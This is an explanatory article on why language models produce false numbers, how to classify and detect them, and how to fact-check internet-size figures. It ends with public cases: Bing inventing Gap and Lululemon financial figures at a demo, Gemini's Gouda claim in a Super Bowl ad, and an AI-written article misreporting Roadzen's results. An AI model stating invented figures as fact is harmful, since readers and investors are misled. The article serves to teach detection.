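# Fabricated Numbers and Facts in Language-Model Output, and How to Detect Them

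## What is a fabricated number, and how does it differ from other errors?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. When people ask them for populations, prices, growth rates or dates, the figures they give are sometimes false. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. A *fabricated number* is a figure that the model states as fact although neither its training text nor any document supplied with the question contains it. Many wrong figures are not fabricated in this sense. A model may copy a real number from the wrong row of a table or repeat a mistake published years earlier. These errors look alike on the screen, but the evidence that exposes an invented growth rate will not expose an outdated one.

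### How a model writes a number

Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again, a loop that *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes for language models in general. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

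P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T the last, and the upright bar means "given".

Models differ in how many steps they take to write a number. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), GPT-J, an open model, represents every whole number up to 520 as a single token, and the version of Meta's Llama in the same experiments does so up to 999. Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, uses a separate token for each digit, so it writes a figure such as 48,213 one digit at a time. It produces the "4" before anything on the page determines whether the number will be in the thousands or the millions.

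The digits are less haphazard than this suggests. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and trained small predictors on its internal activations, the values it computes while processing the input. Before the model had written any digits, these predictors got the order of magnitude of its next number right more than 90 percent of the time. At least in this task, the activations held information about the number's size in advance, which counts against the stronger reading of a claim in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) that models process numbers as "semantic tokens" and not as mathematical values. But the predictors' target was the model's own output, and an activation can encode a false figure as clearly as a true one.

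A language model generates text without looking up facts. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in that text aren't labeled "true" or "false". When thousands of documents give the same height for the same mountain, the right digits become the most probable continuation and the model writes them. When the figure appears only once or not at all, some digits are still more probable than others, and the model writes those. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise says in its risk profile for generative AI that the same process of statistical prediction produces both accurate and inaccurate output. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues on statistical grounds that errors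 become unavoidable for facts without repeated support in the training text.

Digit patterns common in written numbers can also affect a model's answers. In most collections of real-world figures, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30 percent for 1 and under 5 percent for 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found the same skew in a 22.4-terabyte training collection, then tested six open models on arithmetic problems whose answers used all ten digits equally often. In the output of one model, Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits instead of 10, and the first wrong digit in incorrect answers was skewed even more strongly towards small values. The study tested only small models on arithmetic, so it does not establish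 that errors in recalled facts, such as population figures, are skewed the same way.

All of this describes *answering from memory*, where the model has only what training left in its parameters. *Retrieval* means fetching documents or data while answering. In an early example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to issue text commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on a page, or quote a passage. Software stored each quotation with the title and domain of its page. After browsing, the model received the question and the quotations and composed its answer from them. The team wanted references so that human graders could judge accuracy without repeating the research.

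Search changes the odds, because the correct figure may now stand in the text just before the answer, where copying it is the likely continuation. It also gives the reader a page to open. The final step is still token prediction, though, and the page may be wrong. In February 2025 the AI summary at the top of Google's search results presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, a case that A. Shao (2025) recounts in *New sources of inaccuracy?*

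### False to the text, or false to the world

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without a stimulus, which they say a language model cannot have. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false memories without intent to deceive. NIST adopted that term, and noted that some commenters objected to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human traits to software. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, whose method compares repeated answers to one question, uses "confabulation" only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

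A larger disagreement is about what to check a statement against when deciding whether it is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history. In early research on machine translation, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied the word to any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one. The word came to cover false statements about the world only later.

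The same number can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a supplied text which states that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 gives the correct year but contradicts the text. This is an error if the user asked for a summary, but not if they asked when Google was founded. Liu and colleagues therefore require anyone who measures hallucination to specify which source counts as the truth and which one takes priority in a conflict. Each claim in an output is then labelled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a news report states that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed the expected $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the $2.1 billion correctly but adds that the company beat expectations, an error that checking the figure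 alone would miss.

Another example from the same paper shows that its scheme is too narrow for numbers. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The model has a retrieved document saying that the place is fictional, but answers with a capital and "a population of two million people". The scheme counts the capital as false but the population only as unknown, because no record exists to contradict it, so the population on its own would not be a hallucination. Yet when a model invents a figure, very often nobody has published the true one. The definition at the head of this section therefore includes statements that merely lack support.

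*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) narrows the term differently, counting a statement as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's input or its training data. A false figure that agrees with false training text is then a failure of "factuality", and so is an outdated one. The paper separates the two because their remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge. The test is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and the paper itself uses Wikipedia as material that most models have presumably seen. Either kind of false figure also misleads a reader who relies on it, so it makes more sense to call them all false numbers and separate them by origin.

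*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so published error rates need to be read with their definitions in mind. For example, in the summarization literature, the common term "extrinsic hallucination" meant a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute, but in *HalluLens* it means one inconsistent with the training data.

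### Six kinds of false number

The appearance of a false figure seldom reveals its origin. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 wrong answers to numerical questions in HaluEval, a collection of deliberately induced hallucinations, and found that most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. Checking whether a number is about the right size will catch few errors like these. Identifying an error's origin requires outside evidence, and what to look for depends on the kind of error.

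The plainest kind of fabricated number is the *invented* number, which has no source at all. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes experts testing a question-answering system for research papers. They found performance scores and percentage differences that the papers did not contain, and a reference to "table 19" in a paper with four tables. If the model worked from a document, a reader can check the number against it. Checking is harder when the model answered from memory, because nobody can search everything it trained on, and failing to find a number is only limited evidence that it was invented. Better evidence is a cited source that lacks the figure, or confirmation from the relevant agency that it never measured the quantity. Asking the question again can also help, since an invented answer may change. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot,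 asked for one researcher's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong.

A *blended* number mixes several true ones. Suppose a statistics office first estimates growth at 2.0 percent and later revises it to 2.6, and a model states 2.3. No source contains 2.3, so it is also a fabricated number, but it is close to the truth and will pass a casual check. Detecting it requires the full run of published estimates with their dates. Those estimates show that the office never published 2.3, but they only suggest that the model blended the two figures.

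A *repeated falsehood* is a false figure that people published before the model repeated it, such as the claim that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. A web search makes the error harder to catch, because it finds plenty of pages that agree, many of them copied from each other. The checker has to trace the figure back to whoever first stated it and find out what they measured. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't help much either, because a model that learned a common misconception will tend to give it every time.

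An *out-of-date* number was once correct. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that training text stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. The text also contains older information from before that date. A model might give the 2010 census count when asked for a country's present population. A checker can identify this error when the number exactly matches an earlier edition of the same series but not the latest one. This requires having both editions and knowing which date the question was about.

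A model can also give the *right figure for the wrong quantity or place*. Shao and colleagues asked a Llama model to double the last term of a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, and it took 1.81 as the last term. The same kind of error can attach a figure to the wrong country, year or column heading. Searching the source for the digits will find them and seem to confirm the answer. Only the number's label in the source shows the error, so the checker has to make sure the answer and the source agree on what was counted, where and when.

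The last type is an error of *unit or arithmetic*, such as writing millions for billions or answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5 (the correct result is 30), an example from Alansari and Luqman's *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). A correctly calculated figure may not appear in any source, so a figure's absence from the sources doesn't show that it is wrong. A checker can test it by confirming the inputs and redoing the calculation or conversion. Digit and unit errors may be more typical of people than of models. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* found next to none in HaluEval or in a set of 245 wrong answers to Japanese questions, though short answers to quiz questions rarely require unit conversions.

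One figure can have more than one fault, of course: an old number may also be in the wrong unit.

### How to measure errors and checkers

To test a detection method, researchers need a list of claims whose truth they already know. They build it by *claim extraction*, splitting a text into single statements that can each be checked. The split has to preserve hedges, because "about 70 percent" and "70 percent" are different claims. For the test to be fair, researchers must also decide in advance how much rounding to accept. The checker, a person or a program, then flags the claims it judges false. The counts in this table are made up for illustration.

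| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| True claims | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The *detection rate*, which technical papers call "recall", is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 30 of 40, or 75 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 30 of 50, or 60 percent. A checker can raise either measure by letting the other fall. Flagging every claim, for example, yields a detection rate of 100 percent and a precision of 20 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a checker that flags nothing would still be right on 160 of the 200 claims.

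Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same checker is applied to a more reliable text, with 8 false claims among 200, it still catches three quarters of the false claims (6) and wrongly flags one in eight of the true ones (now 24). Its precision drops to 6 in 30, or 20 percent. Precision measured on a test set full of errors will therefore be higher than in ordinary use.

*Abstention* means that the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, counts wrong answers separately from questions the model did not attempt. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of these questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older model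 was slightly more accurate, but the newer one made about a third as many errors. An "error rate" can mean the share of all questions a model got wrong, which was 26 percent for the newer model, or the share of attempted questions it got wrong, which was 54 percent (26 out of 48).

Abstention can also reduce the number of correct answers a model gives. In one *HalluLens* test, every question had an answer in Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57 percent of the questions and was wrong on 27 percent of those it answered. GPT-4o declined 4 percent and was wrong on 45 percent of those it answered, but it correctly answered 53 percent of all questions, compared with 32 percent for Llama.

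*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with a weather forecast in which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many days, and it should rain on 30 percent of them. A model that states 90 percent confidence in each of a hundred figures is overconfident if only 60 are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated even when most of its figures are wrong, as long as it states 20 percent confidence in each and one in five is right. A reader would then at least know to check them.

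## How big is the internet, and how would one check the answer?

Published figures for the internet's size count people, addresses, websites or bytes, and those in bytes alone differ by a factor of more than 800,000. Language models learn from pages that carry such figures. Nobody seems to have published a transcript of a model answering this question falsely, so the examples below come from web pages that people wrote. A reader would check a chatbot's figure the same way, but the chatbot may not give a source to start from.

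### What there is to count

The best-documented measure of the internet's size is the number of people online, although it doesn't show how much data they produce. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, put the number at 6.3 billion on 3 November 2026, or 76 percent of the world's population. In the same announcement, it raised its 2025 estimate from 6 billion to 6.1 billion after receiving newer data, so a model that still gives 6 billion for 2025 is repeating the earlier official figure. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) gives 6.15 billion for the start of October 2026, or 73.9 percent. Dividing each count by its percentage gives a world population of about 8.3 billion, so the two sources' percentages differ almost entirely because of their user counts. DataReportal warns that countries report their numbers late and that real growth is probably higher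 than its figures suggest.

Domain names (addresses such as example.org) are easier to count because registries keep lists of them. CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* (2026), a summary of the industry's quarterly brief, gives the latest total, 411.6 million at the end of September 2026. DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) gives a total of 401.6 million three months earlier. These totals don't show how many names have websites, and an owner can hold a name for years without putting up a site.

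The company Netcraft runs a monthly survey that counts the websites that respond to it. Its *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) reports 1,494,915,628 sites on 305,348,459 domains, or about five sites per domain. The responding domains are roughly three quarters of those registered at the end of June. The site count is exact only for that one survey. Netcraft's *June 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) reports that the number of sites running on OpenResty, one kind of server software, fell by 42.9 million in a month, a drop of more than a third. In July it rose again by 39.5 million. Rounding the total to 1.5 billion websites therefore keeps about as much precision as the count supports.

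An article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026) on how quickly new websites appear cites a count of about 1.47 billion sites for September 2026, of which only some 218 million, or 15 percent, were active. Most of the others were parked domains or something similar. A chatbot asked how many websites exist could therefore answer "1.5 billion" or "about 220 million" and have a defensible source for either.

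Nobody has a list of all web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages, can count the pages its software fetched, but not those the software never found or could not open. Live Science's *How Big Is the Internet, Really?* describes how the consultant Maurice de Kunder and his colleagues estimated the total by searching Google and Bing for 50 common words. They knew how often each word occurs in print generally, so they could extrapolate from the number of pages containing it to the total number of pages. After subtracting the estimated overlap between the two engines, they arrived at at least 4.66 billion pages in March 2016. SlashGear's *How Big Is The Internet?*, a later article, gives nearly four billion from the same project. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the web shrank, because the method covers only pages that search engines have indexed, and an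 index can get smaller while the web grows.

People who ask about the internet's size often mean its data, and the answer depends on whether they count the data stored or the data sent over a period. UC Berkeley's *Internet*, a chapter from a study published in 2000, estimated that the public, static pages of the web took up 25 to 50 terabytes, and that everything reachable through the web, including databases, took up 7,500. It also estimated that people would send between 11,285 and 20,350 terabytes of email that year. By these estimates, one year of email was larger than the entire stored web, though people kept only about one message in 17.

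No recent figure for total traffic is as solid as those for users or domains. The numbers still in circulation are old forecasts. Live Science reports that Cisco, the network equipment company, expected traffic to reach 1.1 zettabytes (1.1 × 10²¹ bytes) a year by the end of 2016 and 2 zettabytes a year by 2019. Capacity is a different quantity from traffic. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communications at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues estimated in 2011 that the internet's hardware could carry 3 × 10¹² kilobits per second. If every line ran full all year, that would be about 12 zettabytes, roughly ten times the traffic Cisco expected for 2016.

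Many of the largest recent answers are figures for data *created*. A SlashGear article gives the internet's size as roughly 149 zettabytes made "by 2024" and a projected 181 by the end of 2025. The 149 must be a single year's production, because the article also gives 402 million terabytes a day, or about 147 zettabytes a year, though "by 2024" suggests a running total since computers began. Production also includes data that nobody keeps and data that never goes online. The article's examples of big producers include the particle collider at CERN, whose raw readings few people would call part of the internet.

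### Four answers in bytes

Four figures for stored data are often repeated. BBC Science Focus' *How much data is on the internet?* gives 1,200 petabytes for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook together. Several websites attribute a figure of 5 million terabytes to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Bernard Marr's World Economic Forum article *Big data* gives about 4 zettabytes for 2013. Live Science cites a 2014 paper that put the internet's storage capacity at 10²⁴ bytes.

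In the sequence terabyte, petabyte, exabyte, zettabyte, yottabyte, each unit is 1,000 times the one before. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes and a yottabyte is 10²⁴. Converting the four answers to bytes puts them on one scale.

| Figure as published | Where | In bytes | What it is supposed to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 petabytes | BBC Science Focus | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | Data held by four companies, no date |
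| 5 million terabytes | credited to Schmidt | 5 × 10¹⁸ | "The internet" in 2005 |
| About 4 zettabytes | World Economic Forum | 4 × 10²¹ | The entire internet in 2013 |
| 1 million exabytes | Live Science | 1 × 10²⁴ | Storage capacity of the internet, from a 2014 paper |

The largest figure is about 830,000 times the smallest. Growth does not explain the gap, since the last two figures are only a year apart and differ by a factor of 250. Different definitions explain part of it. The BBC figure leaves out other storage companies, such as Dropbox, and the servers of industry and universities, while the 2014 figure is for capacity, which includes empty disks.

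The range would be even wider if "the internet" meant only the web pages a search engine can find, which is an ordinary use of the term. The blog post *How much data does Google store* (2006) divided the 850 terabytes that Google's engineers had reported for the company's web crawl by an assumed 24 billion pages, which gives about 39 kilobytes a page. At that size, de Kunder's 4.66 billion pages would hold about 180 terabytes, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, over 6,000 times less than the smallest figure in the table. This estimate is rough because pages have grown since 2006.

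Small disagreements may come from the units alone. Some people count a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10 percent more than 10¹², and the blog post uses this convention. For a petabyte, the two conventions differ by nearly 13 percent, so the choice of convention can't explain a factor of 250.

### Checking a figure by hand

The procedure below works for most published numbers, and a later section covers software that attempts the same steps. The easiest tests come first. The first three need only pencil and paper, and catch some errors before anyone has to look for a source.

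1. Restate the claim as a full sentence with a unit, a date and a definition. "The internet is 4 zettabytes" becomes "In 2013, the data stored on all computers connected to the internet came to 4 × 10²¹ bytes." Marr's article supplies the year and the unit. The part about storage on connected computers is a guess at what he meant, and the checker should mark it as one, because the verdict may turn on it.

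2. Test the units and the arithmetic. Convert every amount to the same unit, recompute percentages and add up the parts. Prothom Alo's active and inactive sites, for instance, add up to 30,000 more than its total. The total reads 1,470,405,351 and the parts make 1,470,435,351, so somebody probably dropped a 3 while copying. The slip is harmless here, but the same slip further to the left would not be.

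3. Estimate the order of magnitude from something familiar. The 10²⁴ bytes of the 2014 paper would fill 250 billion hard drives of four terabytes each, about 30 for every person alive today. An older measurement can serve as well. According to Live Science, Hilbert and his colleagues found that all the world's storage, analog and digital, could hold 295 exabytes in 2007, and Hilbert has it doubling every three years. Seven years of such growth gives about 1,500 exabytes for 2014. The paper has a million, for the internet alone. Hilbert's team counted bytes after ideal compression, which lowers their total, though hardly by a factor of several hundred. The figure looks far too high. Still, an estimate like this is a reason to read the paper closely, and the paper's definition of capacity could turn out to be an unusual one.

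4. Trace the figure to its first source. Professional fact-checkers use *lateral reading* here: after a quick look they leave the page and open others, to find out who runs it and what people elsewhere report about the same claim. It helps to search for the number in several units, since 5 million terabytes may appear elsewhere as 5 exabytes. Note the date of each appearance and follow names and links backwards. If the figure came from a chatbot, ask it for a source, but treat the reply as a lead until the source is open on the screen and the figure is in it. Ten pages that copied one speech count as one source, a problem to which a later section returns.

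5. Read what the first source measured, where and when.

6. Look for an independent measurement, made by other people from other data. Two estimates that agree are worth little if one of them is the other with a growth rate applied.

7. Give a verdict, and keep it to what the evidence supports. The claim may be right, wrong, out of date or unsupported. It may also be *not checkable* or *ill-defined*.

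The last two verdicts differ in whether there is a definite quantity to find. The number of bytes that four named companies stored on a given day is definite, and the companies could work it out, but outsiders cannot. BBC Science Focus gives neither a date nor a source for its 1,200 petabytes, so that figure is not checkable. The only comparison at hand, Marr's mention of a single Facebook storage cluster of around 100 petabytes in 2012, suggests that the figure was at least possible for its time. "The size of the internet" on its own is ill-defined, because even someone with access to every computer on earth would have to decide whether to count private files, copies and empty disks.

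After the first step, it is often worth asking a chatbot again with the definition included. Anyone can look up the answer to "How many people used the internet in 2026, according to the ITU?" A figure for the size of the internet in zettabytes can be hard to disprove, because the person defending it can always choose another definition.

### 2,800 zettabytes, or 2.8 exabytes

Live Counter's *How Big Is The Internet?*, a page of running tallies that the Wayback Machine archived in September 2018, gives the internet's size in 2012 as "2800 Zettabytes or 2.8 exabytes". The first figure is 2.8 × 10²⁴ bytes and the second is 2.8 × 10¹⁸ bytes, a million times smaller, so at least one is wrong.

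The next two sentences on the page settle which. They put the same amount at 2.8 billion terabytes and reckon that it would fill 700 million drives of four terabytes:

2.8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² bytes = 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes = 2.8 zettabytes

700 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹² bytes = 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes = 2.8 zettabytes

One of the original amounts is therefore 1,000 times too large and the other 1,000 times too small. The writer evidently swapped the units and meant 2,800 exabytes, or 2.8 zettabytes. This fits the following year's figure of 3.7 zettabytes and the page's own conversion table, which lists 1,000 exabytes to the zettabyte. Anyone who copied only the first half of the phrase, 2,800 zettabytes, or a model that learned it, would repeat a number nearly three times the 10²⁴ bytes in the 2014 paper.

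Correcting the unit shows what the writer meant, but not whether the internet held 2.8 zettabytes in 2012. The page attributes that figure only to unnamed "large IT sites". It also gives 7.7 zettabytes for the beginning of 2016 and 40 for 2020, but at least the 2016 figure, and probably the 2020 one too, was calculated from the 2012 figure and adds no independent evidence. The page mentions growth of 40 percent a year, and 2.8 × 1.4³ is 7.7. Continuing at that rate to 2020 gives about 41. Marr's 4 zettabytes for 2013 is close to Live Counter's 3.7, but neither page names a source, so nobody can tell whether these are separate measurements or both come from the same report.

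One figure on the page can be checked against an independent source. Live Counter puts internet traffic in 2016 at about 26,500 gigabytes per second, or 0.84 zettabytes over the year, and Cisco forecast 1.1 zettabytes. That is reasonable agreement for numbers of this kind. But the comparison covers only traffic, so it doesn't support the page's figure of 2.8 zettabytes for the amount of data stored. That figure is plausible in size, but it is printed in the wrong units and remains unsupported.

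### 0.004 percent of the internet

In *How Big is the Internet?*, McGuigan credits Schmidt with estimating that the internet holds roughly 5 million terabytes and that Google had indexed about 200 of them in its seven years, "or .004% of the total size". Marr repeats the percentage and dates it to 2010.

These figures pass the arithmetic test. 200 divided by 5,000,000 is 0.00004, or 0.004 percent, and McGuigan's conversions to 5 billion gigabytes and 5 trillion megabytes are also correct. But a person or a language model could make up two of the numbers and calculate the third correctly, so one would still need to check whether Schmidt ever gave such figures.

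Schmidt gave similar figures on 8 October 2005 at the annual conference of the Association of National Advertisers in Phoenix. He estimated that there were approximately 5 million terabytes of information "out in the world" and that about 170 terabytes had been indexed. Search Engine Watch's *Schmidt Talks To Advertisers, Mentions 300 Year Timeframe (again)* names Elinor Mills of News.com as the reporter who was there. Her report survives in Newswatch's *Google ETA?* (2005), and History of Information's *It Could Take 300 Years to Index All the World's Information* also quotes the passage containing these figures.

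Between there and McGuigan, the world's information became the internet, and 170 became 200. The first change already appears in Softpedia's *How Big Is the Internet*, an account of the same speech that has Schmidt describing an internet "made up of 5 million terabytes" but keeps the 170. The percentage shows that the second change came before the division, because 170 out of 5 million is 0.0034 percent, which would round to 0.003. Marr's date of 2010, which is five years late, is a third change.

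A reader spotted the first change in August 2010, commenting under McGuigan's article that in the transcript Schmidt had asked how much information there was in the world, and had taken the 5 million terabytes from a study from the year before. The comment has no link, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the news report and adds that the figure was not Google's, which the report doesn't mention.

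The other numbers in the speech can be partly checked. Schmidt also said, citing "a math exercise", that indexing everything would take 300 years. At the average pace of Google's first seven years, about 24 terabytes a year, it would take over 200,000. The 300-year estimate must therefore depend on indexing speeding up enormously, and the reports do not explain how. Google's engineers gave the size of the crawl in 2006 as 850 terabytes, five times Schmidt's 170 within about a year. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since an index need not store every page the crawler collects, and the blogger who did the division suspected that Google was keeping several versions of each page. Either way, the amount is in the hundreds of terabytes, so 170 is believable.

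The figure of 5 million terabytes for the internet in 2005 can be checked against an estimate by Berkeley researchers, who put everything reachable through the web in 2000 at 7,500 terabytes. They had the public web growing by 7.3 million pages a day, enough to double it in about a year. If the whole web had doubled every year until 2005, it would have grown 32-fold, to around 240,000 terabytes, or about a twentieth of 5 million. The Berkeley estimate is not fully consistent, because the chapter describes the databases and dynamic pages as 400 to 550 times larger than the public pages, while its terabyte figures make them 150 to 300 times larger. That discrepancy is too small to explain a twentyfold gap.

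McGuigan's claim is therefore wrong as stated, although most of it comes from a real speech. It attaches a figure to the wrong quantity and changes one input. The original version is not much more reliable. *All the world's information*, a blog post on a University of California, Irvine site, asked at the time whether the total covered only written and digitized material from developed countries, and whether it included information that people were generating live. The answers are not in the news reports.

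### Five exabytes since the dawn of civilization

Five million terabytes is five exabytes, a figure Schmidt used again in 2010. He told several audiences that humanity had created five exabytes of information up to 2003 and was now creating that much every two days.

The reports differ in how sure Google's CEO sounds. In Adweek's *Google CEO to Editors*, he tells newspaper editors the figure is "roughly" five exabytes. Edgar's *Fact-checking the information exa-ggeration*, relying on a report of Google's annual shareholders meeting, quotes him as saying "exactly five exabytes". By August, at a technology conference at Lake Tahoe, he was saying "something like" five, according to a press account quoted by History of Information. Adweek's version also gets the unit wrong, explaining an exabyte as roughly a million gigabytes, which is a petabyte. The shareholders heard the correct conversion,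 a billion gigabytes.

Matt Edgar looked for the source and found a 2003 post on Language Log, a blog about language. Its author was complaining about the claim that five exabytes would hold all the words humans had ever spoken, which a *New York Times* article of 12 November 2003 had just repeated, and called it a canard. So the five-exabyte figure was in print seven years before Schmidt's speeches, but it referred to spoken words rather than to all information, as he used it.

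Edgar's search stops there, but the Berkeley chapter on the internet belongs to a larger study of how much information the world produces. The 2000 chapter doesn't give a total of five exabytes. The study's second edition, from 2003, estimates that people stored about five exabytes of *new* information on paper, film, disks and tape in 2002 alone. The date and size both fit, so this estimate is the most likely origin of Schmidt's figure, and perhaps also of the 5 million terabytes in his 2005 speech. If so, an estimate of one year's output was later repeated as the output of all history up to that year.

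Hilbert's measurements allow a check that doesn't depend on this reconstruction. They put the world's storage capacity at 295 exabytes in 2007, doubling every three years, which implies roughly 117 exabytes in 2003. Some of that capacity was unused and much of it held copies, while Schmidt may have meant only originals. Even so, it would be odd if all the information ever created had filled about 4 percent of the available space.

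The second half of Schmidt's sentence, five exabytes every two days, comes to a little over 900 exabytes a year. At the shareholders meeting, he estimated that people could reach 800 exabytes of information through the internet. By his own numbers, the world created more information in one year than people could reach through the whole internet. Both figures can be true only if most of what people and machines create is thrown away or stays offline, which is one more reason to distinguish the amount of data created from the size of the internet.

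Edgar's deeper objection was to the idea of the total. To count what people made before computers, someone has to decide how many bytes a medieval manuscript is worth. A typed transcript takes up a fraction of the space of a short video. Photographs of every page take up far more than the transcript, and if those count, the patterns in handwoven cloth might count too. Marr gives about 50 petabytes for everything people have ever written, in all languages, stored as text. That is a hundredth of five exabytes, and scans of the same pages could easily make up the difference.

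The claim is therefore ill-defined as a statement about all information since the dawn of civilization, and no archive could settle it. It is also unsupported as a report of what researchers had found, and probably comes from misreading an estimate for 2002.

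## Which false numbers from language models have reached the public?

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the magazine Fast Company tested it by asking for a news article about Tesla's latest quarterly results. The article read smoothly, but its financial figures matched nothing Tesla had reported. ChatGPT couldn't search the web at the time, so it relied on its training data. The magazine told its readers that the figures were made up.

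Two months later, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot made up financial figures even though the right document was available. At a demonstration for reporters, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's vice president for search, asked it for the "key takeaways" from the clothing company Gap's latest earnings report. Bing replied with financial figures and a comparison with Lululemon, another clothing company (Fortune, 2023). The errors went unnoticed until the following Monday, when Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, published a blog post about them. He had not set out to find errors, according to *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, a CNBC article reprinted by South Western Times.

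Brereton looked for each figure in the companies' reports for the third quarter of 2022. The AI Incident Database preserves his post as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). The table shows the main discrepancies. "Adjusted" means that the company left certain one-off items out of the calculation.

| | Bing's answer | The company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% unadjusted) |
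| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) |
| Gap, expected net sales | growth in the low double digits | a fall in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

The 37.4 percent figure is real but mislabeled. The 5.9 percent and $0.42 figures appear nowhere in the report, and The Verge also found no 5.9 percent when it made its own comparison. Those two figures are fabricated unless Bing took them from another document. Brereton left that possibility open for two more figures in the answer, a forecast operating margin of about 7 percent and forecast earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share.

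Some of Bing's figures were right, including Gap's net sales of $4.04 billion and Lululemon's cash and inventory. The wrong ones were also plausible, except for the sales forecast, which turned an expected fall into growth. Lululemon is more profitable than Gap on every measure in the table, in every column, so someone who knew the two businesses roughly would have seen nothing odd in those figures. Microsoft told reporters that it expected the system to make mistakes during its preview period.

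False company figures can also reach investors. The Motley Fool, an investment website, reported in an AI-generated article that Roadzen, an insurance technology company, had missed analysts' revenue forecasts by more than 50 percent. Roadzen said the article's analyst estimates were wrong. According to Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data*, several outlets shared the article and Roadzen's stock fell 10.2 percent. Roadzen had also just published its quarterly results, so the article may not account for the whole fall.

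### Gouda and the world's cheese

For the Super Bowl in February 2025, Google made 50 advertisements, one for each US state, about small businesses that used its Gemini model. In the Wisconsin advertisement, a cheese shop owner asks Gemini for help describing Gouda. According to the on-screen text, Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". The travel blogger Nate Hake called this "unequivocally false" on X and suggested that cheddar and mozzarella were more popular (Ivanova, 2025, *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper of a mistake*).

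No good worldwide count exists to check the claim against, so the evidence is indirect. Gouda isn't among the ten most popular cheeses in US Department of Agriculture data. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell University, thought Gouda was probably the most traded single variety but almost certainly not the most eaten. He guessed that the most eaten was Indian paneer or the fresh cheeses of South America and the Near East. Somebody may have mistaken a share of trade for a share of consumption, but nobody has traced the figure to such a mistake.

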